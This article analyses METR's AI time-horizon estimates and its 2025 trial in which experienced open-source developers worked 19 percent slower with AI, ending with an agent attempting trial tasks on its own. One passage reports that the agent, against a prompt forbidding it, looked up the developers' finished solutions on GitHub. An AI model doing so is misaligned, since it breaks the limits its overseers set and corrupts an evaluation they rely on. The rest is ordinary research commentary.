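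For a two-hour task, 23 percent therefore seems more plausible than 3 percent. But this estimate is based on only ten timings, and a large project could take much longer to learn than METR's own analysis code. The choice of curve also matters, since Ord's constant failure rate would put the chance of success on a ten-hour task at about 0.1 percent instead of 9 percent. METR also did not run Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its internal issues, so these percentages only illustrate how much the estimate can change depending on whose time is counted.

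All the assumptions that add to the contractor's time push in the same direction. Even if a model's one-hour horizon and its SWE-bench score were both exactly right, it would fail most of the two-hour tasks that an experienced maintainer gave it to do alone.

### Messy tasks

Besides differing in familiarity, ordinary work is unlike METR's tasks because it often has unclear goals, depends on other people or changes while someone is doing it. METR called this messiness and drew up 16 yes-or-no questions to measure it. These cover, for example, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, whether the worker has to seek out information, and whether the instructions leave out some of what the work is graded on. The pandas fix would get a point for the last of these, since the bug report left out the release note that the maintainer required.

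A task's messiness score is the number of questions answered "yes". METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. Each additional point on the messiness score lowered their success rate by roughly 8 percent. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained, so two tasks with the same length and score could still differ greatly in difficulty. METR chose the 16 questions behind the score partly because it expected them to matter for AI, which may exaggerate the effect.

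The rate of progress was about the same on messy and clean tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slowing or levelling off. But its messiest tasks were still fairly tidy, so these results provide little evidence about work that would score 12 or 15 for messiness.

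One small experiment shows how hard it is to guess what an AI will find difficult. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. METR made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer saying which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", while the document was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for that exact name, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't name the report, it searched more widely.

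### From a horizon to time saved

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's job for a day. One reason METR gives is whose time it measured, and another is that nearly all of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can grade.

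An employer cannot simply hand AI every task shorter than the horizon, because half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. METR's task suite is too small to measure a horizon at 99 percent reliability, which would take about 300 varied tasks of each length. Doubling the horizon also would not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if the AI needed help half as often, its remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

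To turn a horizon into a speedup, a researcher would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and finishing the code by hand. METR suggested getting these times from screen recordings or the logs of a program such as Cursor.

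## The 2025 trial and its 19 percent slowdown

METR's developer trial timed people at work, so it measured speedup directly instead of estimating it from a time horizon. Joel Becker, the lead author, told McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that the researchers wanted more realistic tasks than the ones METR had graded automatically. According to TIME, David Rein, who was on the team, doubted that the trial was worth running because it seemed obvious that AI would speed people up a lot.

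### The developers and their projects

The 16 developers came from well-known open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Transformers, a library for running AI models; and the Haskell compiler, which turns code written in that programming language into programs a computer can run. Becker and colleagues report that the developers averaged five years of experience and 1,500 commits, or saved changes, on their projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. Becker told McKenzie that the average participant ranked about third among the hundreds or thousands of contributors to their project.

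This work is demanding even by the standards of professional programming. Goedecke points out in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that almost all the projects METR could name publicly are libraries or compilers, which have to meet a higher standard than, say, a start-up's prototype dashboard. McKenzie thought the developers' pay of $150 an hour might be below the market rate, but it was far more than academic experiments usually pay.

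### From a to-do list to a logged time

Each developer first listed bugs to fix and features to add from their own backlog. Newman (2025), who had early access to METR's paper and could question the researchers, says in *Not So Fast* that developers split large projects into tasks of an hour or two. METR asked for tasks under two hours where possible, but developers expected a good number to take longer.

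METR (2025) gives an example from stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting the characters a reader would see. An emoji of a waving hand with a dark skin tone looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several, so an ordinary function can split it. The issue describing the task gave the new function's name and its three inputs and linked to a related function, but the developer had to work out what should happen in odd cases, such as a starting point beyond the end of the text.

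The developers then forecast how long each task would take if they could use AI and how long it would take if they could not. After both forecasts, METR randomly assigned the task to one of the two conditions.

When AI was allowed, developers could use chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as Cursor. METR bought the Cursor licences and gave everyone a short live training session on it. When AI was disallowed, developers couldn't use any AI tools, including AI-powered autocomplete, and Becker compared working this way to programming in 2019.

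The developers then worked much as they normally would, taking the tasks in whatever order they preferred and recording their screens. After finishing a first version, they submitted it as a pull request and reported how long it had taken. Other developers on the project reviewed the code, and the participants revised it in response, reporting that time separately. For tasks with AI allowed, they also estimated how much time the AI had saved them.

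One participant, who maintains a browser simulator called jsdom, did 19 tasks on weekends between mid-March and late April, and was allowed to use AI on nine of them. The screen recordings came to 31 hours.

### How 246 times become one percentage

The jsdom tasks show why METR couldn't simply compare average times. One task, finding out why some tests ran slowly, was forecast to take 30 minutes but took 4 hours 7 minutes with AI allowed. A bug fix without AI was forecast to take 20 minutes and took 6. When times differ this much from their forecasts, a few tasks that run unexpectedly long can largely determine an average.

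METR dealt with this by fitting a regression, an equation that estimates how one quantity depends on others:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + noise

"AI" is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 if not, and "forecast" is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The number b is the effect of allowing AI, after adjusting for the size of the task. The proportional change in time is e^b − 1, so the reported 19 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.174.

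The logarithm makes the equation compare ratios rather than minutes. The miss on the slow tests (217 minutes too many) is more than 15 times as large as the miss on the bug fix (14 minutes too few) when measured in minutes, but less than twice as large on the logarithmic scale.

The forecasts help correct for chance differences in task size between the groups. Suppose two three-hour jobs land in the AI group and two one-hour jobs in the other. The raw averages would make working with AI look much slower, but comparing each time with its forecast removes most of that distortion. Programmers made the forecasts before they knew which group each task would be in, so any habitual optimism affects both groups alike and doesn't bias the comparison.

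### What the interval allows

METR (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for the slowdown. If METR repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect, provided the equation describes the data well. For a two-hour task, the best estimate is 23 extra minutes, and the interval runs from 2 to 47.

The lower end of the interval is very close to zero. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) passes on a rule of thumb from Akhil Rao, another reader of the study, that an error bar so close to zero signals a fragile result. We can roughly quantify this from the interval, which runs from 0.020 to 0.329 on the logarithmic scale. That implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors above zero. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction,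 about 3 percent of the time.

The trial is much stronger evidence against a big speedup than for a slowdown. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, which is almost six standard errors from the estimate. A slightly different draw of tasks could have pushed the confidence interval across zero, but hardly as far as the developers' prediction.

The 19 percent is also the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Becker told McKenzie that the developers chose not to use AI on about 16 percent of the tasks where they could have. If permission made no difference to those tasks, the whole slowdown came from the other 84 percent, where it would be about 23 percent.

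### What everyone expected

METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes their forecasts from the paper's abstract. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
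| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) | 119 (102 to 139) |

The developers forecast the wrong direction, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that they missed by 43 percentage points. The outside experts were further off, although METR had told them how much experience the developers had with AI tools.

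The developers' estimate afterwards is harder to understand, because by then they had done the work and recorded how long each task took, yet they lowered their estimate of the time saved by only 4 points. To work out the time saved, though, a developer has to compare the 140 minutes a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. A single developer with about 15 tasks of very different sizes would also struggle to see a 19 percent difference in the recorded times.

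Because the experiment was so small, Becker was not sure that people are systematically too optimistic about AI, only that their reports of a speedup are unreliable. That matters to METR because, if those reports were reliable, AI companies could track how much AI is accelerating their research by asking their staff.

### Sixteen people, 246 tasks

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but METR randomized the tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. An unusually fast developer would be fast in both conditions. Recht dislikes calling this a "randomized controlled trial" because there was no separate control group of people. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the tasks done without AI served as the control.

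Recht's more serious objection is that tasks done by the same person can affect one another. The developers chose the order themselves after learning which tasks allowed AI. They might have left one type of task for the end of the day, when they were tired, or learned something on one task that made the next one quicker. Recht thinks the design cannot support a precise estimate, and he would have reported only the average and spread of the times in each group.

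Those effects make the interval less trustworthy. But they could produce the slowdown by themselves only if they consistently fell on the tasks done with AI, for example because developers saved those tasks for their worst hours. Practice with the tools should have shrunk the gap over time, but Goedecke notes that the developers did not get faster with AI as the trial went on.

Recht also objects that the equation assumes the same speedup or slowdown for everyone. But because the assignments were random, b is still a reasonable estimate of the average effect even if AI helps some people and hinders others.

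But results varied a lot between developers, and a quarter of the 16 participants were faster with AI. If each developer had been equally likely to end up faster or slower, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8 percent of the time. That crude test ignores the size of the differences, so it is weaker than the regression, but it treats developers rather than tasks as the unit. It suggests some caution about whether another 16 people would have shown the same slowdown. The figures for individuals don't help, because 15 tasks per person are far too few. One participant's interval ran from a 40 percent speedup to a 200 percent slowdown.

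Recht asked METR to release the data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has published it. Reinhart's *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (2025) uses the data for a statistics exercise in which students model the effect of AI as varying between developers.

### Self-reported times and no placebo

The main result relies on times the developers reported themselves. If they had rounded up more on the AI tasks, perhaps by counting minutes spent waiting for the model while doing something else, that alone could have created an apparent slowdown. METR therefore repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings, and again using the time until the developer opened a pull request. According to Newman, both gave similar results. These checks make careless record-keeping an unlikely explanation, though they can't show whether a developer was concentrating.

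The trial also could not be blinded, so the developers knew when they were using AI. They might have worked unusually hard on the tasks without it, which is known as the John Henry effect. METR reasoned that this enthusiasm would fade as the novelty wore off, narrowing the gap over the course of the trial, but the gap did not narrow.

That is only weak evidence, because a competitive person might stay competitive for 15 tasks. On average, the developers finished the tasks without AI slightly faster than they had forecast, which is unusual for programmers and a small sign of extra effort. But they may have made cautious forecasts.

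If AI had no effect, extra effort would have had to cut the developers' time on tasks without AI by 16 percent to produce the measured gap. That doesn't seem impossible for people who know that someone may watch the recording. If AI cut their time by 24 percent, as they had predicted, extra effort would have had to cut their time without AI by 36 percent, and they would have had to keep that up for weeks. Extra effort could therefore explain a slowdown, but it is unlikely to have hidden a speedup of the size everyone expected.

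Hourly pay raises a similar worry, since it gives developers no reason to hurry. It applied to both conditions, so it would distort the result only if it slowed developers more with AI than without. METR considered paying a bonus for each finished task instead, but thought this could tempt developers to split up their tasks or lower their standards.

### Dropped tasks and broken rules

Unfinished tasks could bias the comparison if some developers gave up on the hardest ones when they couldn't use AI, because the remaining no-AI tasks would look misleadingly quick. Newman reports that developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, against 246 completed, and that the unfinished tasks were evenly divided between the two conditions.

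Six or seven missing tasks are too few to matter much. The gap would close only if each missing task from the group without AI had taken more than 20 times as long, relative to its forecast, as a typical finished task.

The trial has no record of tasks that developers never submitted. At least one participant held back work that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI, and also left out large, open-ended projects because small, well-defined tasks seemed to suit the study better. These omissions don't bias the comparison between the submitted tasks, but the 19 percent slowdown may not apply to the work where AI would have helped most. The same problem became much worse in METR's later experiment.

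Developers breaking the rules could not have produced the slowdown either. Screen recordings and exit interviews showed only rare cases of developers using AI when it was forbidden. Using AI on those tasks makes the two groups more alike, as does ignoring it on tasks that allow it, so either would shrink a real speedup or slowdown but not reverse it.

### More code, and the time after submission

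The comparison would also be unfair if developers did more work on the tasks where AI was allowed, for example by handling more unusual cases or writing more tests. There is some sign that they did, since they added 47 percent more lines of code per forecasted hour on those tasks.

The authors told Newman that they gave this figure little weight. Line counts vary widely from task to task, partly because some files are generated automatically, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had also looked at many measures, so one of them was likely to show a difference by chance. When they read the code, they noticed only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. The slowdown was also larger on tasks where the developers did not report that the work had grown, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained it. Extra thoroughness could still account for a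 few of the 19 points, though extra lines can just as easily be padding.

Revisions after review also take time, so counting only the time before submission would bias the comparison against AI if code written with AI needed fewer revisions, and in AI's favor if that code needed more.

Reinhart's guide to the data shows that METR began collecting revision time only halfway through the trial, so it is missing for the earlier tasks. Newman reports a similar result when the analysis uses only the time before review, which METR has for every task, so the missing records are unlikely to have created the slowdown. But the data include only the participants' own time, so the 19 percent figure would not reflect whether AI made the code harder or easier for other people to review.

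### What the authors did not claim

IT Brew's *AI coding tools might actually be slowing you down* (2025) quotes Becker and colleagues' warning that the slowdown doesn't mean current AI is useless in other realistic, economically relevant settings. They studied only software work and do not claim that their developers represent most of it. Slashdot, quoting a Reuters report, adds that they do not expect the slowdown to apply to junior engineers or to people working on unfamiliar code.

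Becker called the setting "extremely weird" and thought the features that made it weird also drove the result. The developers knew their projects intimately, and the projects were large, old and complicated. The trial's design could not separate the effects of these features, so METR could only suggest which of them caused the slowdown.

Becker said that the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the data were already several months old when METR published the result in July. The authors said that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. They also said that developers could have got more out of the models of the time, for instance with better instructions or a model trained further on the project's own code.

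A repeat of the trial might come out differently because of changes in the developers as well as newer models. Nate Rush, one of Becker's colleagues on the trial, pointed out in a reply to critics that people who rely heavily on AI may become worse at programming without it. Their tasks without AI would then take longer, and the measured speedup would rise even if they worked no faster with AI than before.

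## Why the developers in the trial were slower

METR used a simulated coin flip to decide which tasks allowed AI, so the 19 percent slowdown is an experimental result. The experiment did not test the explanations for the slowdown, because METR did not randomly vary how familiar developers were with a project or how reliable the model was. METR had to rely on interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks to investigate why developers were slower with AI.

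### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 features of the trial that could have contributed to the slowdown and sorted them by the evidence for each.

| Contribution to the slowdown | Features |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Overoptimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; project knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Unclear (10) | Overusing AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; AI enlarging the task; the order of the tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; weaker first versions of pull requests; poor skill with AI tools; waiting for the AI; not getting the most out of the models |
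| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way METR measured time; the statistical method; outdated models |

For some features, the authors compared the slowdown in two groups of tasks by extending the equation behind the main result:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × X + g × (AI × X) + c × log(forecast) + noise

X is 1 for tasks with the feature being studied (for example, tasks of a kind the developer knew well) and 0 for the rest. Allowing AI changes the logarithm of the time by b on unfamiliar tasks and by b + g on familiar ones. Both are fair comparisons because the tasks within each group were randomly assigned to allow AI or not. But g, the difference between the two effects, could have a cause other than familiarity. If the familiar tasks also involved more specialised code, the AI might have done worse on them whoever was using it.

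The groups are also small. Judging by the width of the trial's confidence interval, even if METR split all 246 tasks into two equal halves, the difference between them would be statistically significant only if it were at least as large as that between no slowdown in one half and a slowdown of about 36 percent in the other. With so many comparisons, some differences may be due to chance. METR calls this part of its work speculative and warns against relying on any single piece of it.

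On his weblog, Willison (2025) quotes a similar warning from METR's Nate Rush. Rush thought readers would be tempted to pick the one factor that matched their own experience and decide it explained everything. He guessed that many factors had contributed.

### Where the time went

To see what the developers were doing, METR had people watch 128 screen recordings, 143 hours in all, and label each activity to within about ten seconds. It then dropped recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating, or differed in length from the developer's reported time by more than 20 percent. That left 74 recordings, 44 of them from tasks that allowed AI.

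On those 44 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible. Newman adjusted for tasks taking longer with AI and found that testing and debugging took about as many minutes with or without it. AI saved some time on research and coding, but prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than it saved.

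Developers spent about 9 percent of their time on these tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4 percent waiting for it. If a job took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, they would spend about 11 of those 119 minutes on review and cleanup and about 5 waiting. If the models answered instantly, the job would still take about 114 minutes.

Waiting could have added more than those 5 minutes if it also caused some of the idle time. One developer said the AI took a couple of minutes to make large changes, and another went on Twitter while waiting, but a third never waited more than about 20 seconds. Newman suggests that waiting breaks people's concentration. This fits the experience of the participant who maintains jsdom, who coded without distractions when AI wasn't allowed.

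These recordings are not a fair sample, however. METR labelled the short ones first to get through more of them, and told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The breakdown is a reasonable picture of an ordinary task with AI, but it contains little information about the tasks that went badly wrong.

### Code that needed checking and repair

Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions they got in Cursor. Newman points out that the count includes autocomplete, and ignoring an unwanted autocomplete suggestion takes about a second. A rejected attempt by the agent wastes much more time. The developer has to describe the task, wait, read the result and perhaps test it before finding out it's no good, and then either try another prompt or start again by hand. One developer lost at least an hour this way before throwing out all of the AI's changes.

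Developers also had to spend time on the AI code they accepted. In METR's exit survey, 75 percent said they read every line the AI wrote, 56 percent said they often had to make major changes, and all said they had to change the code at least somewhat. After others reviewed their pull requests, developers spent another 15 minutes on average on tasks with AI and 9 minutes on tasks without it, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

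The jsdom maintainer's experience shows the kind of repairs this involved. When asked to write many tests, the agent kept leaving out the link to the bug each test covered, although the neighbouring files all had one. It also invented new things to test instead of reproducing the reported bug. With a carefully refined prompt, it sometimes produced three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again, and the maintainer had to restart the session. Consistency matters in a codebase of a million lines, although most of these faults would be acceptable in a throwaway project.

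Becker and colleagues think the size and complexity of the projects made the AI less reliable. One developer said the agent made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Another watched it fail to apply an edit and start changing random parts of the file, apparently because the file was too long. Newman notes that the problem may come from the coding tools rather than a basic weakness of the models. Some tools limit how much of a project they send to the model, to keep costs down and responses fast.

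These are only the developers' impressions. The projects that METR could name ranged from about 60,000 lines of code to 8 million, but almost every project had just one participant, so if the slowdown had been worse on the larger projects, nobody could have told whether the project or the developer was responsible. METR also cites earlier experiments that found speedups on small, self-contained programming tasks, but those experiments differed from METR's in many other ways.

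Large old projects also depend on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer gave the example of a line that looks unnecessary but has to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility. The people who work on the project know what data the code will handle, but the model doesn't have that information, and the developer found it very hard to explain in a prompt. Another said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and put its edits in the wrong place.

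Some failures of this kind happen even when the correct answer is written down. The jsdom maintainer once tried to get Google's Gemini to leave out a numbered constant for a new web feature. Older features had such constants, but the published specification for the new one did not. Gemini followed the pattern it had learned, kept the constant, and even made up a value for it, 16. Writing down more of a project's unwritten rules would therefore have fixed only some of the mistakes.

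### The less there is to look up, the less AI can save

Unreliable output makes AI slow to use, but it can still save time if the job would otherwise take long enough. Developers who know the project well need less time to do the job without AI, so there is less time to save. Goedecke, an engineer who uses AI a lot, finds this familiarity the most convincing of METR's explanations. When he knows the code well, he can sometimes almost dictate the fix as soon as he has read the bug report.

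The trial includes a direct but weak test of this idea. For the second half of the tasks, before the coin flip, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (an expert at it). They also rated how much they would need to look up (a lot, an occasional detail, or nothing). AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 for experience than on the rest, and more on tasks they said they could do from memory than on those where they needed to look something up.

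Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, which seems a little generous. With only half the tasks available, the contrast would be statistically significant only if AI made no difference in one group and slowed the other by roughly 55 percent. The two ratings also aren't independent confirmations, because experts usually have less to look up.

The developers' own accounts support this explanation. One had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a developer saves or shares changes. He thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Someone who sets up Git hooks every month would have saved perhaps a few minutes with the same answer. Another developer was stuck on how to write a test for a web page, and Cursor found a solution on the third request. Even people who know a project well have gaps in their knowledge. One developer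 asked Cursor how the project tested its warnings about outdated features, and Cursor found a helper function that the developer didn't know existed.

In all three cases, AI saved time that the developer would have spent finding something out. An expert on the relevant code already knows what they need to, but still has to explain the change to the AI, wait for the AI to write it and read the result. A developer who maintained a very specialised part of a project told METR that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

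The ratings suggest that expertise helped these developers more when they worked alone than when they supervised the AI. Expertise probably still makes AI more useful, since an expert can write a precise prompt and spot mistakes quickly, while a beginner who misses them may only seem to be faster.

Another possible explanation for the ratings is that AI did better on the unfamiliar tasks because those tasks were more ordinary, not because the developers were slower at them. Git hooks and tests for web pages are common, and a model could have learned from many more examples of them online than of code from a specialised part of one project. The trial can't separate these explanations, and they lead to different predictions. If the models were weak on specialised code, a better model could turn the slowdown into a speedup fairly soon. If the developers were very quick, there was little time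 to save, and even a much better model would help only modestly as long as they had to explain each task and check the result.

Developers told METR that the tasks were at the small end of their normal work. AI does better on small, well-defined tasks, but so do experts, so it isn't clear whether this favoured AI or the experts. Willison also thinks familiarity is the factor that stands out most, and adds that the tasks were probably not trivial, because somebody would already have dealt with any trivial issues.

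This evidence compares familiar and unfamiliar work within projects the developers already knew well, so it doesn't show whether they would gain from AI on a project they had never seen. METR's researchers think a substantial speedup there would be consistent with their results. METR had earlier found that contractors needed many times longer than maintainers, so there could be a lot of time to save. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a review of 39 studies also concluded that AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on how well developers know the codebase, their experience and the type of task. Goedecke would like to see METR's experiment repeated on unfamiliar code, which would be a much better test than the ratings.

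### Why they didn't stop using it

Familiarity and unreliable output can explain why AI slowed the developers down, but not why they kept using it. They were free to work without it on any task. If they had known when it was making them slower, they could have stopped using it and kept the slowdown close to zero.

The missing explanation is overoptimism. Before they started, the developers expected AI to save them time, and when they finished, they still believed it had. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said that the evidence for this misjudgement was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. It considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided that this would play down the slowdown, which was a real result.

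The developers could still tell which tasks suited AI better than others, but they expected too much from it on all of them. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, a third or more. The smaller the saving they forecast, the larger the slowdown. If they had used AI only on their most promising tasks, they might have avoided the slowdown, but the trial gives little reason to think they would have become much faster.

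The Decoder (2025) reports an explanation from Quentin Anthony, a participant who finished tasks 38 percent faster with AI. Anthony thinks developers treat language models as a "magic bullet". The model always seems close to solving the problem, so they give it one more try when they should move on. He recommends a firm limit on the time spent with it, which would have helped the developer who lost an hour to a failed attempt.

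The experiment may also have encouraged people to use AI too much. Newman reports that developers who said in the exit survey that they used AI as they normally would accounted for only 70 of the 246 tasks. Those who were experimenting with it accounted for 119, and those who were using it as much as possible for 57. The developers who used it normally were slowed down less, but they still weren't faster with AI. Becker and colleagues did not think the differences between the groups were clear enough to draw a conclusion. The differences might account for part of the 19 percent slowdown, but they aren't evidence that the trial concealed a large speedup.

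Some developers may have accepted a slower pace because the work was more pleasant. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. The jsdom maintainer enjoyed making a game of getting the agent to do all of a repetitive job, but didn't think it was any quicker. Goedecke suspects that time seems to pass faster when work takes less concentration, and he values being able to get something done with AI when he is too tired to program. Giving up some speed for these benefits could be sensible, but a developer who knew they were doing so would not have reported a 20 percent speedup, so at least some of the overuse must have been a mistake.

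### Would more practice have helped?

The most common objection to the trial is that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Before the trial, 93 percent of them had used language models, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. Willison's first reaction was that AI-assisted programming is much harder to learn than people expect, and that METR had mainly measured developers who were still learning.

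Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not. Excluding each developer's first AI tasks, up to eight, made no meaningful difference. The slowdown also did not shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use. Some developers switched from their usual editor to Cursor only for the AI tasks, but those who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24 percent longer with AI.

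The best evidence for the objection was a single developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25 percent faster with AI. Willison and others emphasized this result. After the paper came out, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had underreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both developers included, the estimated speedup for experienced users is roughly zero. Because the group has only two people, with opposite results, it is no longer evidence for either side.

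*Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) reports this correction but still favours the learning-curve explanation. It compares the participants to a carpenter who has used hand tools for years and has just been given a powered saw. METR's half-hour training call covered how to prompt the agent and how to accept or undo its changes, but not how to split up a difficult job for it or notice early that it was going wrong. METR did send some developers occasional tips after watching their recordings, such as to point the agent to the relevant files.

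Rush replied to Willison that people in earlier studies had similar or less experience with their tools, and some of those studies found speedups anyway. Inexperience therefore can't explain why METR's result was different. He also said that before anyone knew the result, most outside reviewers who worried about experience were thinking of prompting, which nearly all of the participants had done before. But he agreed that people might pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial provided little evidence about those.

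Two participants doubted that inexperience with AI tools explained the slowdown. The jsdom maintainer had hardly used an agent before but didn't think this mattered much, because agent mode was easy to learn. Anthony doesn't blame a lack of skill either, but he advises starting new chats often, because models get worse as a conversation grows, and choosing different models for different jobs. People can learn both habits, so his account supports the learning explanation more than he suggests. His own 38 percent speedup is weak evidence that his methods work, because estimates for individual developers in this trial are very uncertain.

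Other research doesn't settle whether lack of practice slowed the developers. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by He and colleagues that followed developers after they adopted Cursor. The developers produced code faster for about two months and then returned to their earlier pace, while warnings about code quality and complexity kept accumulating. If lack of practice were the main obstacle, they should have become faster over time, but the messier code may have hidden any improvement in their skills by slowing them down. Ten of METR's original developers took part in its next experiment, but by then they had better models as well as more practice, so their results can't separate the two effects.

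A lack of basic skill with Cursor therefore probably explains little of the slowdown. It is harder to rule out that an expert would have done better. METR might have missed such people, because someone who relies heavily on AI has a reason to turn down a study that bans it for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason.

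Developers could also have used the same models differently. For each request, Cursor's agent typically wrote no more than a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models produce). METR points out that a system could instead make many attempts and have another model choose the best, much as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70 percent benchmark score. The jsdom maintainer now thinks the best approach would be to write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks and run nine agents at once. If one got stuck for half an hour, there would be other agents' code to review in the meantime.

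## An AI agent retries the trial's tasks alone

Handing whole tasks to agents saves time only if the code they return needs little repair. METR tested this in August 2025 by having an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks that developers had completed in the trial. METR graded the agent's code first with the developers' own tests and then by reading it. METR suspected that a gap between the two grades would help explain how a model with a time horizon of about an hour could slow people down on tasks of similar length.

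The agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none good enough to merge as it stood.

### The tasks and the agent

Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib, the JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that looks for bugs by running a program on many generated inputs. The developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR could use only tasks for which the developer had written tests, and it started with the shortest of those. Selecting tasks this way probably favoured the agent, because short tasks with many tests tend to be clearly defined.

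For each task, METR set up a copy of the project as it stood before the developer's change, with the necessary software installed. The agent could search and edit files and run commands, but it never saw the tests used to grade its work. Both projects discuss their changes in public, and METR's staff read every issue to check that it made sense without private knowledge.

The agent had internet access, and in several attempts it found the developer's finished solution on GitHub, although the prompt forbade it to look at later code. METR threw those attempts out. For each task, METR then randomly picked one of the remaining attempts to review, but it did not have time to review three of the 18. Four of the 15 attempts it reviewed had passed the tests.

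The 38 percent pass rate is close to what the model's time horizon predicts. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a task of 78 minutes, the odds of success are 59 to 78, or a 43 percent chance. But that assumes contractors would take the same 78 minutes as the maintainers. If contractors needed 80 extra minutes to learn the code, the prediction falls to 27 percent. If they took five times as long as the maintainers, it falls to 13 percent, and if they took 18 times as long, to 4 percent. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 19 to 57 percent, which includes the first two predictions and excludes the others. This gives some support for treating unfamiliarity as a fixed delay rather than a multiple of the maintainers' time, though a single average length is a crude summary of 18 different tasks.

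METR similarly concluded that writing the core code for these tasks was no harder than doing its other hour-long tasks. It adds in a footnote that one might even expect the trial's tasks to be easier, because the times came from maintainers. That seems backwards, since an hour of a maintainer's work would take a contractor longer and so should be harder for an agent than a task that takes a contractor an hour.

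### One attempt, from issue to review

One of the four passing attempts was on the stdlib task about extracting part of a text by counting the characters a reader would see. The developer had written 26 test cases for it, which check, for example, that the first three characters of "hello" are "hel", that an emoji of a family of four stays in one piece, and that a negative position counts back from the end of the text.

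The agent's function passed all the tests. It lists every place where one visible character ends and the next begins, then cuts the text at the two places it needs. The developer's version counts the characters with a function that stdlib already had, then goes through the text and copies the characters in range. METR considered the two functionally identical.

The reviewer still found four kinds of fault. First, the code was longer than it needed to be. The agent had written its own helper function instead of using stdlib's counting function, added input checks that METR thought redundant, and included a line to handle a count of zero, which can never happen because the line before it sets the count to at least one. The other faults were inadequate tests, poor or missing documentation, and formatting errors.

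Stdlib requires a lot of supporting material for even a small function. According to stdlib's *contributor overview*, each package needs speed benchmarks, help text, worked examples and type definitions, which describe a function's inputs and outputs for people using the related language TypeScript. The type definitions need their own tests. Stdlib's *CONTRIBUTING.md* says the project is more likely to accept newcomers' work the more closely it follows the project's conventions. These requirements may partly explain why the developers' solutions to METR's 18 tasks changed more than 500 lines on average.

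METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to get one of the agent's pull requests ready to merge, the lowest estimate for any passing attempt. The estimate was 30 minutes for another, which added a function that runs given code on every item in a list. The agent's function returned the original list and skipped empty positions, while the developer's returned nothing and didn't skip them. The tests covered neither difference, and the issue didn't make clear which behaviour was right. The reviewer wasn't sure either, though a stdlib maintainer might well have known.

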